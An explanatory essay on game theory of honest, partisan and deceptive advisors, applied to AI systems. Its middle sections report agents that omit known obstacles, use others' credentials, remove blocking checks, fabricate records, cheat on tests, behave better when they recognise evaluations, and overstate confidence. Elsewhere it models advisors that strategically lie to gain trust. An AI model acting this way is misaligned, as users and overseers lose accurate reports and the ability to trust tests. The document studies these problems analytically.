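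honest: 0.5 + 1.5x = 0.7 − 0.1y

deceptive: 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.7 − 0.3y.

The honest condition gives y = 2 − 15x. Putting this into the deceptive condition gives x = 1/37 and y = 59/37, or about 1.59. A probability can't be greater than 1, so nothing the user could do would make both types indifferent at once, and the mixed solution is not an equilibrium. The appendix prints both values and goes on to calculate that the honest AI makes recommendations 117 times in 118 and the deceptive one 44 times in 59. (Its own equations would give 116 in 117 and 29 in 39.)

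The real equilibria follow from what each type gains by sending plain data instead of a recommendation:

honest: 1.5x + 0.1y − 0.2

deceptive: 0.8x + 0.3y − 0.5.

The honest AI gains more from sending plain data than the deceptive AI does. The difference is 0.7x − 0.2y + 0.3, which is at least 0.1 because y can't exceed 1. So if the deceptive AI is willing to send plain data, the honest one always sends it.

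Now suppose the AI sometimes sends plain data. If the deceptive AI ever sends it, the honest AI always does, so at least 60 per cent of plain data comes from honest AIs. If the deceptive AI never sends it, all plain data comes from honest AIs. Let r be the user's probability that the AI is honest after she receives plain data. Being trusting earns her 0.3 + 1.7r and being wary earns her 0.4 − 0.4r, so she is trusting whenever r is above 1/21, which it is because r is at least 0.6. Plain data then earns the honest AI 2 and the deceptive AI 1, and a recommendation never earns either of them more than 0.7, so both always send plain data.

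The only other possibility is that neither type ever sends plain data. Both send recommendations instead, so the user's probability that the AI is honest stays at 0.6. She is trusting after a recommendation only if that probability is above 2/3, so she is wary, and each type gets 0.7. Everyone is worse off than with plain data, and the user averages 0.36 instead of 1.32. This equilibrium survives only if she would be suspicious of plain data. An honest AI would switch to plain data if she would then be trusting more than 2 times in 15, so she has to believe that anyone who sent it would be honest with a probability of 1/21 or less.

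Bayes' rule can't rule out that belief, because she never receives plain data in this equilibrium. Game theorists therefore use further tests of which beliefs are reasonable after an unexpected message. One test, D1, comes from a 1987 paper by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel. As *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains it, the user asks which type has more to gain from the message. If every response that would let one type at least break even would make the other type strictly better off, she should assume the message did not come from the first type.

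Here, the deceptive AI does at least as well by switching to plain data if the user trusts it at least 62.5 per cent of the time. The honest AI gains from switching if she trusts it more than about 13 per cent of the time. Under D1, she must therefore believe that unexpected plain data came from an honest AI. She would then trust it, both types of AI would switch to plain data, and the equilibrium with recommendations would no longer hold.

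A weaker test called the intuitive criterion would not remove this equilibrium. It rules out a type only if that type could not gain from the message under any reasonable response, and both types would gain if the user were trusting. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses D1 partly because it allows a direct comparison of the two types' incentives. Both tests are judgements about which beliefs are sensible, and a user who stays suspicious does not violate any rule of probability.

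The figure of 1/21 is the belief at which the user would be indifferent between her two responses. Swaminathan and Danks misread it as showing that users come to distrust an AI that simply provides data, and they warn of a general loss of trust. In the equilibrium that survives D1, the user receives plain data every time and trusts it, while in the other she would distrust plain data but never receives any. Their conclusion that both types prefer to make recommendations fails for the same reason. The argument about the doctor's diagnostic program does not depend on this game.

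The user can't tell which type of AI she has in either equilibrium, but she could if the game changed slightly. Suppose sending plain data reduced either type's payoff by 0.5, perhaps because the AI had to document every source. An honest AI that she trusts would still get 1.5, more than the 0.7 it would get from a wary response. A deceptive AI that copied it would get only 0.5, so it would do better to send a recommendation, even though she would be wary. Any reduction between 0.3 and 1.3 has this effect. The reduction doesn't have to be larger for the deceptive AI, because the honest one gains more from her trust.

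### Estimating α for an AI advisor

The user of a commercial AI system has to estimate α from how such systems behave because, unlike the player in the chess experiment, she doesn't start out knowing what share of advisors are honest.

*Truthful AI Advisors* is the most direct test of AI systems as advisors with a conflict of interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues planned to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages across five levels of bias and five wordings of the prompt, with 200 states of the world for each combination.

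Every model reported the exact state when it had no bias and added the bias to the state when it had one. The biased messages were still very informative. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), they averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. (The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.) The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed accurate and honest communication. An instruction to be honest would therefore give little protection to a user who doesn't know the bias.

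These results can't give a value for α, because the experimenters assigned the advisors their biased aim. They show how models speak when they have such an aim, but not how likely a model is to have one, which a user also needs to know. The results do suggest that newer models have more of the skill a strategic advisor would need. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, and the other models almost never did.

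It is unclear how much of this was calculation. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave the models an impossibly large number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the true intervals instead in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, but no other model did so more than 2 per cent of the time. The other models may have been reproducing a formula from their training data.

Developers and government testers have looked for deception in models that were not set up to deceive. Much of this work concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and then report what they did. These reports are a kind of advice, because users rely on them to decide whether the work is finished. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This is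 the same kind of omission as the missing drug study. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes audits in which OpenAI used other AI agents to search for failures. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the institute regards them as lower bounds. When the testers asked the models afterwards what they had done, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of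 the cases, so asking a model to confess is no more reliable than asking it whether it is honest.

A single proven lie would reduce α to zero as Dworczak and Smolin define it, so the 14.1 per cent does not mean that GPT-5.4 has an α of 0.86. Under that definition, tests can show that an advisor is deceptive far more easily than they can show that it is honest. Most users would find it more useful to know the probability that a system gives honest advice on decisions like theirs. Hacking exercises are poor evidence of that probability if the decision is about a pension. Audits are also limited, because an auditor that searches hard for failures learns which ones are possible but not how often users will meet them.

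### Tests that the advisor can recognise

Even a test of the right kind of decisions can fail if the advisor knows it is being tested. Suppose α is 0.6 and an honest advisor always passes. A deceptive advisor passes whenever it recognises the test, and otherwise misbehaves half the time. The table shows α after the advisor has passed one test or twenty.

| How a deceptive advisor recognises tests | α after one pass | α after twenty passes |
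|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | Above 0.99 |
| Each test separately, with 80% probability | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 80% of deceptive advisors recognise every test, the rest none | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Always | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two middle rows look identical after one test, but further tests help a great deal in one case and hardly at all in the other. If a feature shared by the whole set of tests lets the advisor recognize them, a developer gains little by running more.

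A test is informative only if the advisor can't tell it from real use, or would behave the same way if it could. Some tests of ability meet the second condition. A driving candidate who has never learned to park can't do it just because she knows she is taking an exam. People can easily fail such a test on purpose, but a good result is hard to fake. Honesty is easier to fake because a deceptive advisor can tell the truth whenever it expects somebody to check.

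Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as well as American models.

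Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and a deceptive model would have reason to hide how well it could recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

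Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less often when they thought they were being observed. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work that links spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

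*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

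The line told the model that this was a test and roughly what the test measured. A study from OpenAI suggests that knowing what a test measures may matter more than knowing that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

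Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose and naming the wrong one moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The tests only roughly matched real work, and six models are a small sample. Still, a user who estimated α from these tests would have been too pessimistic, whereas the usual worry is that tests make models look too good.

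Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some tests on transcripts of real internal work, but concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. OpenAI has found that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results.

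Realistic tests also make real use look more like a test. Suppose a deceptive advisor gains 5 points from a lie in real use but loses 20 points from a lie in a test, because the developer withdraws it. It expects to gain from lying only if it thinks the chance of a test is below 20 per cent. Doubt about whether it is being tested would then keep it honest in most conversations, but it could still wait to lie until it was sure it wasn't being tested.

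### Mistakes and deception

An honest advisor may give false advice by mistake. One way to tell mistakes from deception is to ask the same question when the advisor has a reason to mislead and when it has none. When the models in *Truthful AI Advisors* had no bias, they reported the state exactly, so their exaggerations with a bias could not have been errors. Li and colleagues cite the MASK benchmark, which was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

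A user who can't run such an experiment can check whether the advisor's errors tend to benefit its maker. Suppose a program has recommended 40 bad funds, and 32 of them pay its maker a commission. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either kind of fund, 32 or more of the 40 would pay a commission only about once in 11,000 cases. That is strong evidence of bias but not of an intention to deceive, because the program might have learned about funds mostly from their sellers' brochures.

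Harmful behaviour can come from a misunderstanding as well. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as including security notifications, so it switched them off. The UK institute cautions that what it calls cheating can happen without an intention to deceive. A deliberate falsehood also doesn't prove that an advisor is adversarial. The doctor's diagnostic program deliberately misleads her so that her patients get the right diagnosis.

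The distinction between mistakes and deception matters most when a user tries to predict what an advisor will do next. Mistakes don't depend on whether anybody is watching or on how much the advisor could gain, so an error rate from a test should hold in real use if the questions are similar. A rate of deception may not hold, because a deceptive advisor can act honestly until nobody is watching or it has more to gain.

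## How suspicion changes what an honest advisor says

In the models so far, such as Sobel's, honest advisors told the truth and only deceivers thought about their reputations. But an honest advisor that expects to be consulted again also wants the user to believe it next time, and lying may be the best way to achieve that.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action by race. The scientist is not racist, but he has concluded that the policy is a poor response to racism. A racist would also oppose it, so if the scientist says what he thinks, the policy maker will consider him more likely to be racist and give less weight to his advice on other subjects. Even if he cares only about good policy, he may therefore recommend affirmative action while believing it is a mistake. If the policy maker expects this, she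 learns little from the scientist's support for affirmative action, even when it is sincere.

### How a true statement can reduce trust

In Morris's model, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the advisor has evidence about which it is. The user chooses a number a and loses (a − state)², so she does best by setting a to her probability that the state is 1. An honest advisor also wants to minimize her loss, while a partisan advisor wants a to be as high as possible. After choosing, she learns the state, revises her probability α that the advisor is honest, and consults the same advisor about a second, unrelated decision.

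Suppose α, the user's probability that the advisor is honest, is 0.6. Suppose also that the advisor always knows the state, an honest advisor tells the truth and a partisan always says "1". If the advisor says "1" and is right, α stays at 0.6, because both types would say "1". If the advisor says "0", α rises to 1, because a partisan never says that. If the "0" turns out to be false, the user can still attribute it to an honest mistake. An honest advisor that knows the state is 1 can therefore raise α from 0.6 to 1 by lying.

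That reading of a false "0" makes sense only if honest advisors can be wrong. Morris finds another equilibrium when advisors have perfect information. In it, the user treats any false statement as proof of bias, and both types of advisor tell the truth if they care enough about the second decision. He therefore assumes that the evidence is sometimes misleading. The table uses evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time and starts from an α of 0.6.

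| What the user observes | α if a partisan always says "1" | α if a partisan with evidence for 0 says "0" half the time |
|---|---|---|
| "1", and the state is 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| "1", and the state is 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| "0", whatever the state | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A partisan also benefits from being trusted later, so it may say "0" now to look honest, as the last column shows. This makes "0" weaker evidence of honesty. With these numbers, a partisan does this only when the second decision matters to it more than about 1.6 times as much as the first.

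But a partisan can't say "0" as often as an honest advisor does. If it did, it would lose no trust by saying "1", and it would go back to saying "1" every time. So whenever the messages carry any information, "1" lowers α and "0" raises it, whether or not the statement is true.

### When no information survives

An honest advisor with evidence for state 1 must weigh the harm of lying now against the benefit of being trusted later. The following figures are new calculations from Morris's formulas and assume a partisan advisor that always says "1".

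If the user expects honest advisors to tell the truth, she chooses 0.67 after hearing "1" and 0.10 after hearing "0". The advisor puts the probability of state 1 at 0.90, so lying by saying "0" would raise her expected loss on this decision from 0.14 to 0.73. The trust gained by lying would reduce her expected loss on the second decision by only 0.033. The honest advisor should therefore tell the truth unless the second decision matters more than 18 times as much as the first. The threshold is 9 times if α starts at 0.3 and 96 times if it starts at 0.9, so honest advisors have the most reason to lie when users already distrust them.

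Suppose the user expects an honest advisor with evidence for 1 to say so only half the time. She then chooses 0.37 after "0" instead of 0.10, because some honest advisors who say "0" have evidence for 1. Lying therefore does less harm, and the threshold falls from 18 to about 4. The less often honest advisors say "1", the less harm they do by saying "0" instead. Once the second decision matters more than 18 times as much as the first, honest advisors won't keep saying "1" even occasionally.

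Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough compared with the first, the advisor's message about the first conveys no information in any equilibrium. As honest advisors switch to saying "0", a partisan also loses its reason to say "1", since the user wouldn't believe the message and would trust the advisor less afterwards. Both types end up sending the same messages, and the user chooses 0.5 whatever she hears.

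An advisor that badly wants to prove its honesty therefore cannot do so. With the costly signals discussed earlier, a stronger wish to be trusted can help an honest advisor distinguish itself from a deceptive one, because the signal stays costly. Here, saying "0" is costly only because it harms the user's decision, and it does less harm as she stops believing it.

Suspicion damages honest advice on decisions that matter little compared with what comes later. A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help, because a patient advisor has more to gain from establishing its reputation quickly. In an example from Morris, an informative equilibrium may not exist even when the honest advisor is extremely patient and the partisan is extremely impatient.

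### Why the deceiver has to be partisan

An adversarial advisor does not cause this problem, because it has no favourite answer for an honest advisor to avoid. The deceiver in the earlier example is right 74 per cent of the time, and an honest advisor is right 90 per cent of the time. If α starts at 0.60, a true statement raises it to about 0.65 and a false one lowers it to about 0.37, whether the statement was "0" or "1". Morris notes that with an adversarial deceiver there is always an equilibrium in which the honest advisor tells the truth.

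Honest advisors also still tell the truth if partisans are equally likely to favour either answer and the advisor can say only "0" or "1". With a wider range of answers, they would give answers closer to the middle to avoid sounding like either kind of partisan.

Suspicion of mere incompetence can have a similar effect. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) describes an investment adviser who hears good news about a crazy-sounding scheme. Suppose 5 per cent of such schemes succeed, a competent adviser's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one's is right 60 per cent of the time. A competent adviser who hears good news should still put the chance of failure at 68 per cent. Suppose also that his client is initially 60 per cent sure he is competent and will learn the outcome whatever he says. He can then expect her confidence in his competence to average 41 per cent if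 he reports the good news and 56 per cent if he reports bad news instead. He may withhold the good news so that she will listen to his more ordinary advice later.

The distortion can also go the other way. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the politically incorrect position for the sake of their reputations.

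### The friendly chess advisor

Morris's result assumes the user finds out whether the advice was right. A chess player often can't tell, even after the game, whether a move was good. So the result may not show that the honest advisor in the chess proposal can speak freely, even though the deceptive one is adversarial.

Miller and colleagues point out that the best move can look strange to a human, as studies of solved endgames have shown. A friendly advisor may therefore need to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. Telling her that it is friendly would give her little reason to trust it, because a deceptive advisor could say the same thing.

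Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's own move would give her a 50 per cent chance of winning. The best move would give her 90 per cent but looks so odd that she would play it only 30 per cent of the time. A more natural move would give her 80 per cent, and she would play it 95 per cent of the time. Suggesting the best move gives her an average chance of 62 per cent, while suggesting the natural one gives her 78.5 per cent. A friendly advisor should suggest the natural move until she would play odd-looking moves about 71 per cent of the time. Her suspicion lowers her chance of winning by 11.5 percentage points compared with always following the best advice, although she rejects only 5 per cent of the advice she gets.

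A player learns little about an advisor's honesty from how natural its suggested moves look, since an adversarial advisor also chooses moves that look good. If adversarial advisors suggested only natural-looking moves, an odd move would be good evidence of honesty. But if a player reasoned that way, adversarial advisors would soon suggest odd moves too.

### Whether shading the truth is deception

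The friendly chess advisor does not clearly deceive anyone. If the player takes a suggestion to mean "this will help you more than your own move", the suggestion is true. If she asked whether the move was the strongest available and the advisor said yes, the advisor would be lying.

Morris's honest advisor has a weaker defence. It has evidence for 1, says "0", and gains trust because the user thinks it probably saw evidence for 0. She may know that advisors do this and allow for it by choosing 0.37 instead of 0.10. But the advisor believes the right number is 0.90, so it has still misled her about the current decision. Its intention to help her may be a reason to forgive the lie, but what it said is still untrue. Morris distinguishes this from a harmless kind of political correctness, in which speakers choose different words but listeners can still work out exactly what they mean.

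An advisor that wants the user to succeed but shades its answers counts as misaligned in Dworczak and Smolin's model. If she applies their rules with α set to the probability that the advisor means well, she will trust its reports too much.

### Changing one's mind or sticking to it

In Morris's model, every decision concerns a new state, so an advisor can say "1" today and "0" tomorrow without contradicting itself. On a question that stays open for months, such as whether masks slow an epidemic, an advisor that changes its answer admits that its earlier advice was wrong. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, argue that people then distrust experts either way, because revising advice looks like ignorance and repeating it looks like bias.

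The model uses a pot that is either blue or red and stays the same colour throughout. Each ball drawn from it matches the pot's colour 60 per cent of the time. In each round of the experimental version, the advisor privately sees three draws and recommends a colour, and the user then guesses the pot's colour. The advisor is unbiased with probability p. Otherwise, it is equally likely to want the user to always guess blue or always guess red.

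If the user sees no draws of her own, she should always follow the recommendation, however small the probability p that the advisor is unbiased. The advice is her only information, and even a small p makes it slightly better than a coin toss. Unbiased advisors can then report honestly.

This no longer holds when she has enough information of her own or the advisor is likely enough to be biased. If the advice changes, she can infer that the advisor is unbiased, because biased advisors never change their advice in this equilibrium. She can also infer that the evidence is close. It did not favour the new colour one round earlier, so draws of that colour can now outnumber the others by at most three. If she has seen four more red balls than blue ones herself, she should guess red, even though an advisor she now knows is unbiased has just switched to blue.

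Repetition has limited value for a different reason. A calculation from Kamijo and colleagues' assumptions, with p at 0.5, shows that no number of consecutive "blue" recommendations can raise the probability of blue above about 70 per cent, because a biased advisor would have sent them all anyway. If the user's own draws included three more reds than blues, they would outweigh all of these recommendations. Kamijo and colleagues prove that users would then reject some honest advice, but they do not work out how an unbiased advisor would respond.

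In an online version of the game, 262 participants played, mostly paired as advisor and user. Users who had no draws of their own and faced a possibly biased human followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time, although they should always have followed it. They followed it less often after it changed, and also less often the longer it stayed the same. When users knew the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did.

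Unbiased human advisors changed their recommendations an average of 3.66 times in the first ten rounds, compared with 2.61 for programs that weighed all the evidence. The human advisors seem to have been following recent draws rather than trying to look impartial, since in 89.5 per cent of their decisions they recommended whichever colour had come up more often in the latest three draws. Users did become more confident that an advisor was unbiased when it changed its recommendation more often, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation that had just changed.

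Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could reduce the problem, since users followed programs somewhat more often than people, but the evidence is mixed. The increase was largest for biased advisors, which users had less reason to follow. When a program might be biased, users penalised it for changing its recommendation almost as much as they penalised a human, though they penalised it only about a quarter as much for repeating one. The experimenters also told users exactly how the programs worked, including their error rates, which users of commercial AI systems rarely know.

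### When an AI says how confident it is

When an AI states its confidence, it gives the user information about the task, its own ability and its honesty at once. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI to try it. Some tasks are easy for the AI and others are hard, and more tasks are easy for a more capable AI. The AI knows whether a task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. An honest AI reports truthfully, while a strategic one tries to collect as many fees as possible. The user sees how well the AI does only on the tasks she gives it.

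Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs her 6, and the AI charges 2. Delegating is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 60 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that the AI succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is honest, and that it is equally likely to find 70 or 30 per cent of tasks easy. If every strategic AI always reports high confidence, a report of high confidence implies a 73 per cent chance of success, so she delegates.

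If the AI then succeeds, her probability that it is the more capable kind rises from 0.50 to 0.65, while her probability that it is honest falls from 0.60 to 0.53. A strategic AI was more likely than an honest one to claim high confidence, so the claim is evidence against its honesty even when the AI succeeds. A true "1" has the same effect in Morris's model.

Her suspicion can also stop her from using an honest AI at all. If she thought only a quarter of tasks were easy for it, she would put its chance of success after a high report at 57 per cent and do the task herself, even though an honest AI that made that report would have succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

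Arghal and colleagues prove that in the two-period game, the strategic AI never reports truthfully in an equilibrium where its reports affect what it earns. If the user expected truthful reports, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so a strategic AI could claim high confidence on a hard task without losing any trust. Claiming low confidence on an easy task can benefit a strategic AI only if the user thinks fewer than half of AIs are honest.

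The honest AI in this model always reports its true confidence, by assumption. If it could misreport, it would have a motive to understate its confidence. When strategic AIs always claim high confidence, a low report proves honesty, so an honest AI that cares about helping the user later might give up an easy task now to prove its honesty.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the strategic role and its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. On real mathematics questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when it was asked directly and by about 19 points in the game. When it reported at least 90 per cent confidence, its answers were right 86.8 per cent of the time outside the game and 74.0 per cent inside it.

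They calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest AI. If she knew the AI's habits, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the same report covers both easy and hard tasks, and she cannot tell them apart however sceptical she is.

### Making it safe to speak plainly

A user can start by penalising true statements no more than the evidence justifies. In Morris's example with a partisan that always says "1", a correct "1" should lower α, the probability that the advisor is honest, only from 0.60 to 0.57. A user who treats a correct "1" as proof of bias gives honest advisors a much stronger reason to avoid saying "1" even when it is true.

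She can also ask for evidence she can check later. Morris observes that if an advisor can prove afterwards what it saw, concern for its reputation encourages it to tell the truth. In the pot example, an advisor that could show she was looking at seven red draws and eight blue ones could change its mind without seeming ignorant. Private information also helps. In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, users with draws of their own followed fewer wrong recommendations, and their guesses were no less accurate overall.

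An organisation can keep one answer from affecting how people receive the next, for example by having different people take the advice each time without seeing earlier answers. Whether this helps depends on how much the later decision matters compared with the first. In the example from Morris's model, suppose the second decision matters 20 times as much. A user who remembers the first answer gets no information from it and loses 0.25 on average. If she could not remember it, the honest advisor would tell the truth and she would lose 0.18. When the decisions matter equally, the honest advisor tells the truth even if she remembers, and what she learns about the advisor reduces her average loss on the second decision from 0.181 to 0.169.

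When an AI states its confidence, a designer can change what users see and what they earn. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 180 participants could accept an AI's recommendation or pay to check it. When participants received feedback after every item and a score for their decisions, they checked more often, and their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations fell by roughly half. The AI reported uncertainty the same way throughout, so the study does not show how a strategic AI would respond to more careful users.

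Tying payment to results can remove the motive to exaggerate. In the delegation example, suppose the supplier charges 1 for each success and pays the user 1.5 for each failure, instead of charging a flat fee of 2. The supplier gains 0.75 on average from an easy task and loses 0.75 on a hard one, so a strategic AI trying to maximize its supplier's income would report both truthfully. The user would still delegate easy tasks and do hard ones herself. An honest AI would no longer have to understate its confidence to distinguish itself from a strategic one. But the supplier would earn less per easy task, so it might refuse the arrangement.

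Morris also considers an advisor that values telling the truth even when nobody believes it. Every lie makes such an advisor worse off, however little harm the lie does, so its honesty does not break down as easily. This suggests rewarding an AI for the truth of each answer separately from how well the user does in the long run. An AI trained only for the user's long-run success could learn that she does better when it hides some of what it knows.

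## Whether to tell users what kind of advisor they have

Someone other than the user may know which type of advisor she has. The organisers of the chess experiment know which advisor each player drew, a regulator may know which brokers earn commissions, and a developer may have unpublished test results. They could tell the user her advisor's type, only the odds of each type, or nothing.

### What knowing the type is worth

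In the earlier yes-or-no question, the user answers correctly 60 per cent of the time by herself. The advisor knows the answer and is honest with probability α = 0.7. If she knows the advisor's type, she follows an honest one and is always right, and she ignores an adversarial one and is right 60 per cent of the time. As with the doors, doing the opposite of what an adversarial advisor recommends would not help. On average, she is right 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 per cent of the time.

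If she knows only the odds, she should still follow the advice, but she will be right only 70 per cent of the time. The whole loss comes from the adversarial advisor, which lowers her accuracy from 60 per cent to zero.

When α is 0.5, following the advice would make her right only half the time, so she answers the question herself. The adversarial advisor no longer misleads her, but she also loses the honest advisor's help, which would have raised her accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent.

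| α | Right if she knows the type | Right if she knows only the odds | Gain from knowing the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| 0.7 | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| 0.9 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

Uncertainty about an advisor's type can make a user trust it too much or too little. Knowing the type helps most at 0.6, where she can't decide whether to listen. An adversarial advisor benefits only while she believes it, so a patient one may tell the truth at first.

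If nobody tells her the odds either, she has to guess them. If she puts α at 0.5 when it is really 0.7, she loses 10 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the advice. If she makes the opposite mistake, she loses the same amount by following it. For a single decision, she can use her expected value of α. If she thinks α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, she should act as though it were 0.7 and follow the advice. A cautious user who plans for the lower figure answers the question herself and is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 70.

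The usefulness of a label also depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose an auditor labels each advisor honest or adversarial and is right nine times in ten. At an α of 0.7, a user who follows only advisors labelled "honest" is right about 83 per cent of the time, not far below the 88 per cent she would get from perfect labels. If the auditor is right only six times in ten, an advisor labelled "adversarial" still has a 61 per cent chance of being honest, so she should follow it despite the label.

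### How hiding a bias can improve advice

A user who knows that her advisor is adversarial can learn nothing useful from it, but she may still learn something from a partisan advisor. How much a partisan advisor tells her can depend on what she knows about it. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) compare a rule that forces a biased expert to disclose its bias with a situation in which users can learn about the bias only from the expert's advice. They find many cases in which both the expert and the user do better without the rule.

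A new example with the same states and squared losses as Crawford and Sobel's model shows how this can happen. Half of the advisors want the user's action to be 0.3 above the state, and the other half want it 0.3 below.

If the user knows which way her advisor leans, it can't credibly tell her anything, because its bias is above 0.25. She chooses 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. If she doesn't know, there is an equilibrium in which the advisor says either "low" or "high", and she responds with 0.34 or 0.66. Advisors that lean upwards say "high" when the state is above 0.2, and those that lean downwards say it when the state is above 0.8. Her average loss falls to 0.058, and the advisor's falls from 0.173 to 0.090.

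Suppose an upward-leaning advisor observes a state of 0.1 and so wants an action of 0.4. If the user knew its bias, she would find a report of "low" very convincing. She might choose 0.1 after "low" and 0.6 after "high", and the advisor would say "high" because 0.6 is closer to 0.4. If she doesn't know its bias, "low" might also come from a downward-leaning advisor that is exaggerating, so she responds to it with a milder 0.34. That is close enough to 0.4 for the upward-leaning advisor to admit that the state is low.

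If a user secretly learned her advisor's bias after hearing its message, she could interpret the message better and reduce her loss to 0.043. But if advisors expected her to find out, they would stop saying anything useful, and her loss would rise to 0.083.

Li and Madarász find that hiding the bias lets the more biased type of advisor communicate more precisely, and that the less biased type may also benefit if the two are biased in different directions. An honest advisor gains nothing from being indistinguishable from a biased one, because users would believe it completely if they knew it was honest.

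The argument also assumes that advisors choose their messages strategically. Disclosure would help a user whose advisor simply adds its bias to the truth. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly did this.

### What silence means when the bias is known

*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes another way disclosure can hurt the user. Sometimes the expert has no information, and the user can't tell whether it is silent because it knows nothing or because it is hiding something. Once she knows that it is biased upwards, she suspects that its silence means the state is low, so she chooses a lower action. This is a mistake whenever the expert knows nothing. The paper finds that mandatory disclosure hurts her if the bias is small.

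The size of the bias matters because it determines how much an expert would hide. To take a new example, suppose an expert knows the state half the time and can prove it, and its bias is equally likely to be 0.2 upwards or 0.2 downwards. A user responds to silence with 0.5 if she doesn't know the direction of the bias, and with 0.42 if she knows it is upwards. The expert hides an equally wide range of states whether or not the user knows the direction. Telling her the direction therefore doesn't help her when the expert knows the state, and makes her guess worse when it doesn't, so her average loss rises from 0.052 to 0.056.

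Suppose the expert always wants the highest possible action, or always the lowest. If the user knows which, an expert who wants the highest action can hide only states below 0.41, instead of every state below 0.5. Telling her then lowers her average loss from 0.0625 to 0.057. She still loses when she misreads an ignorant expert, but she gains more from exposing an informed one.

### How doubt can force a source to say more

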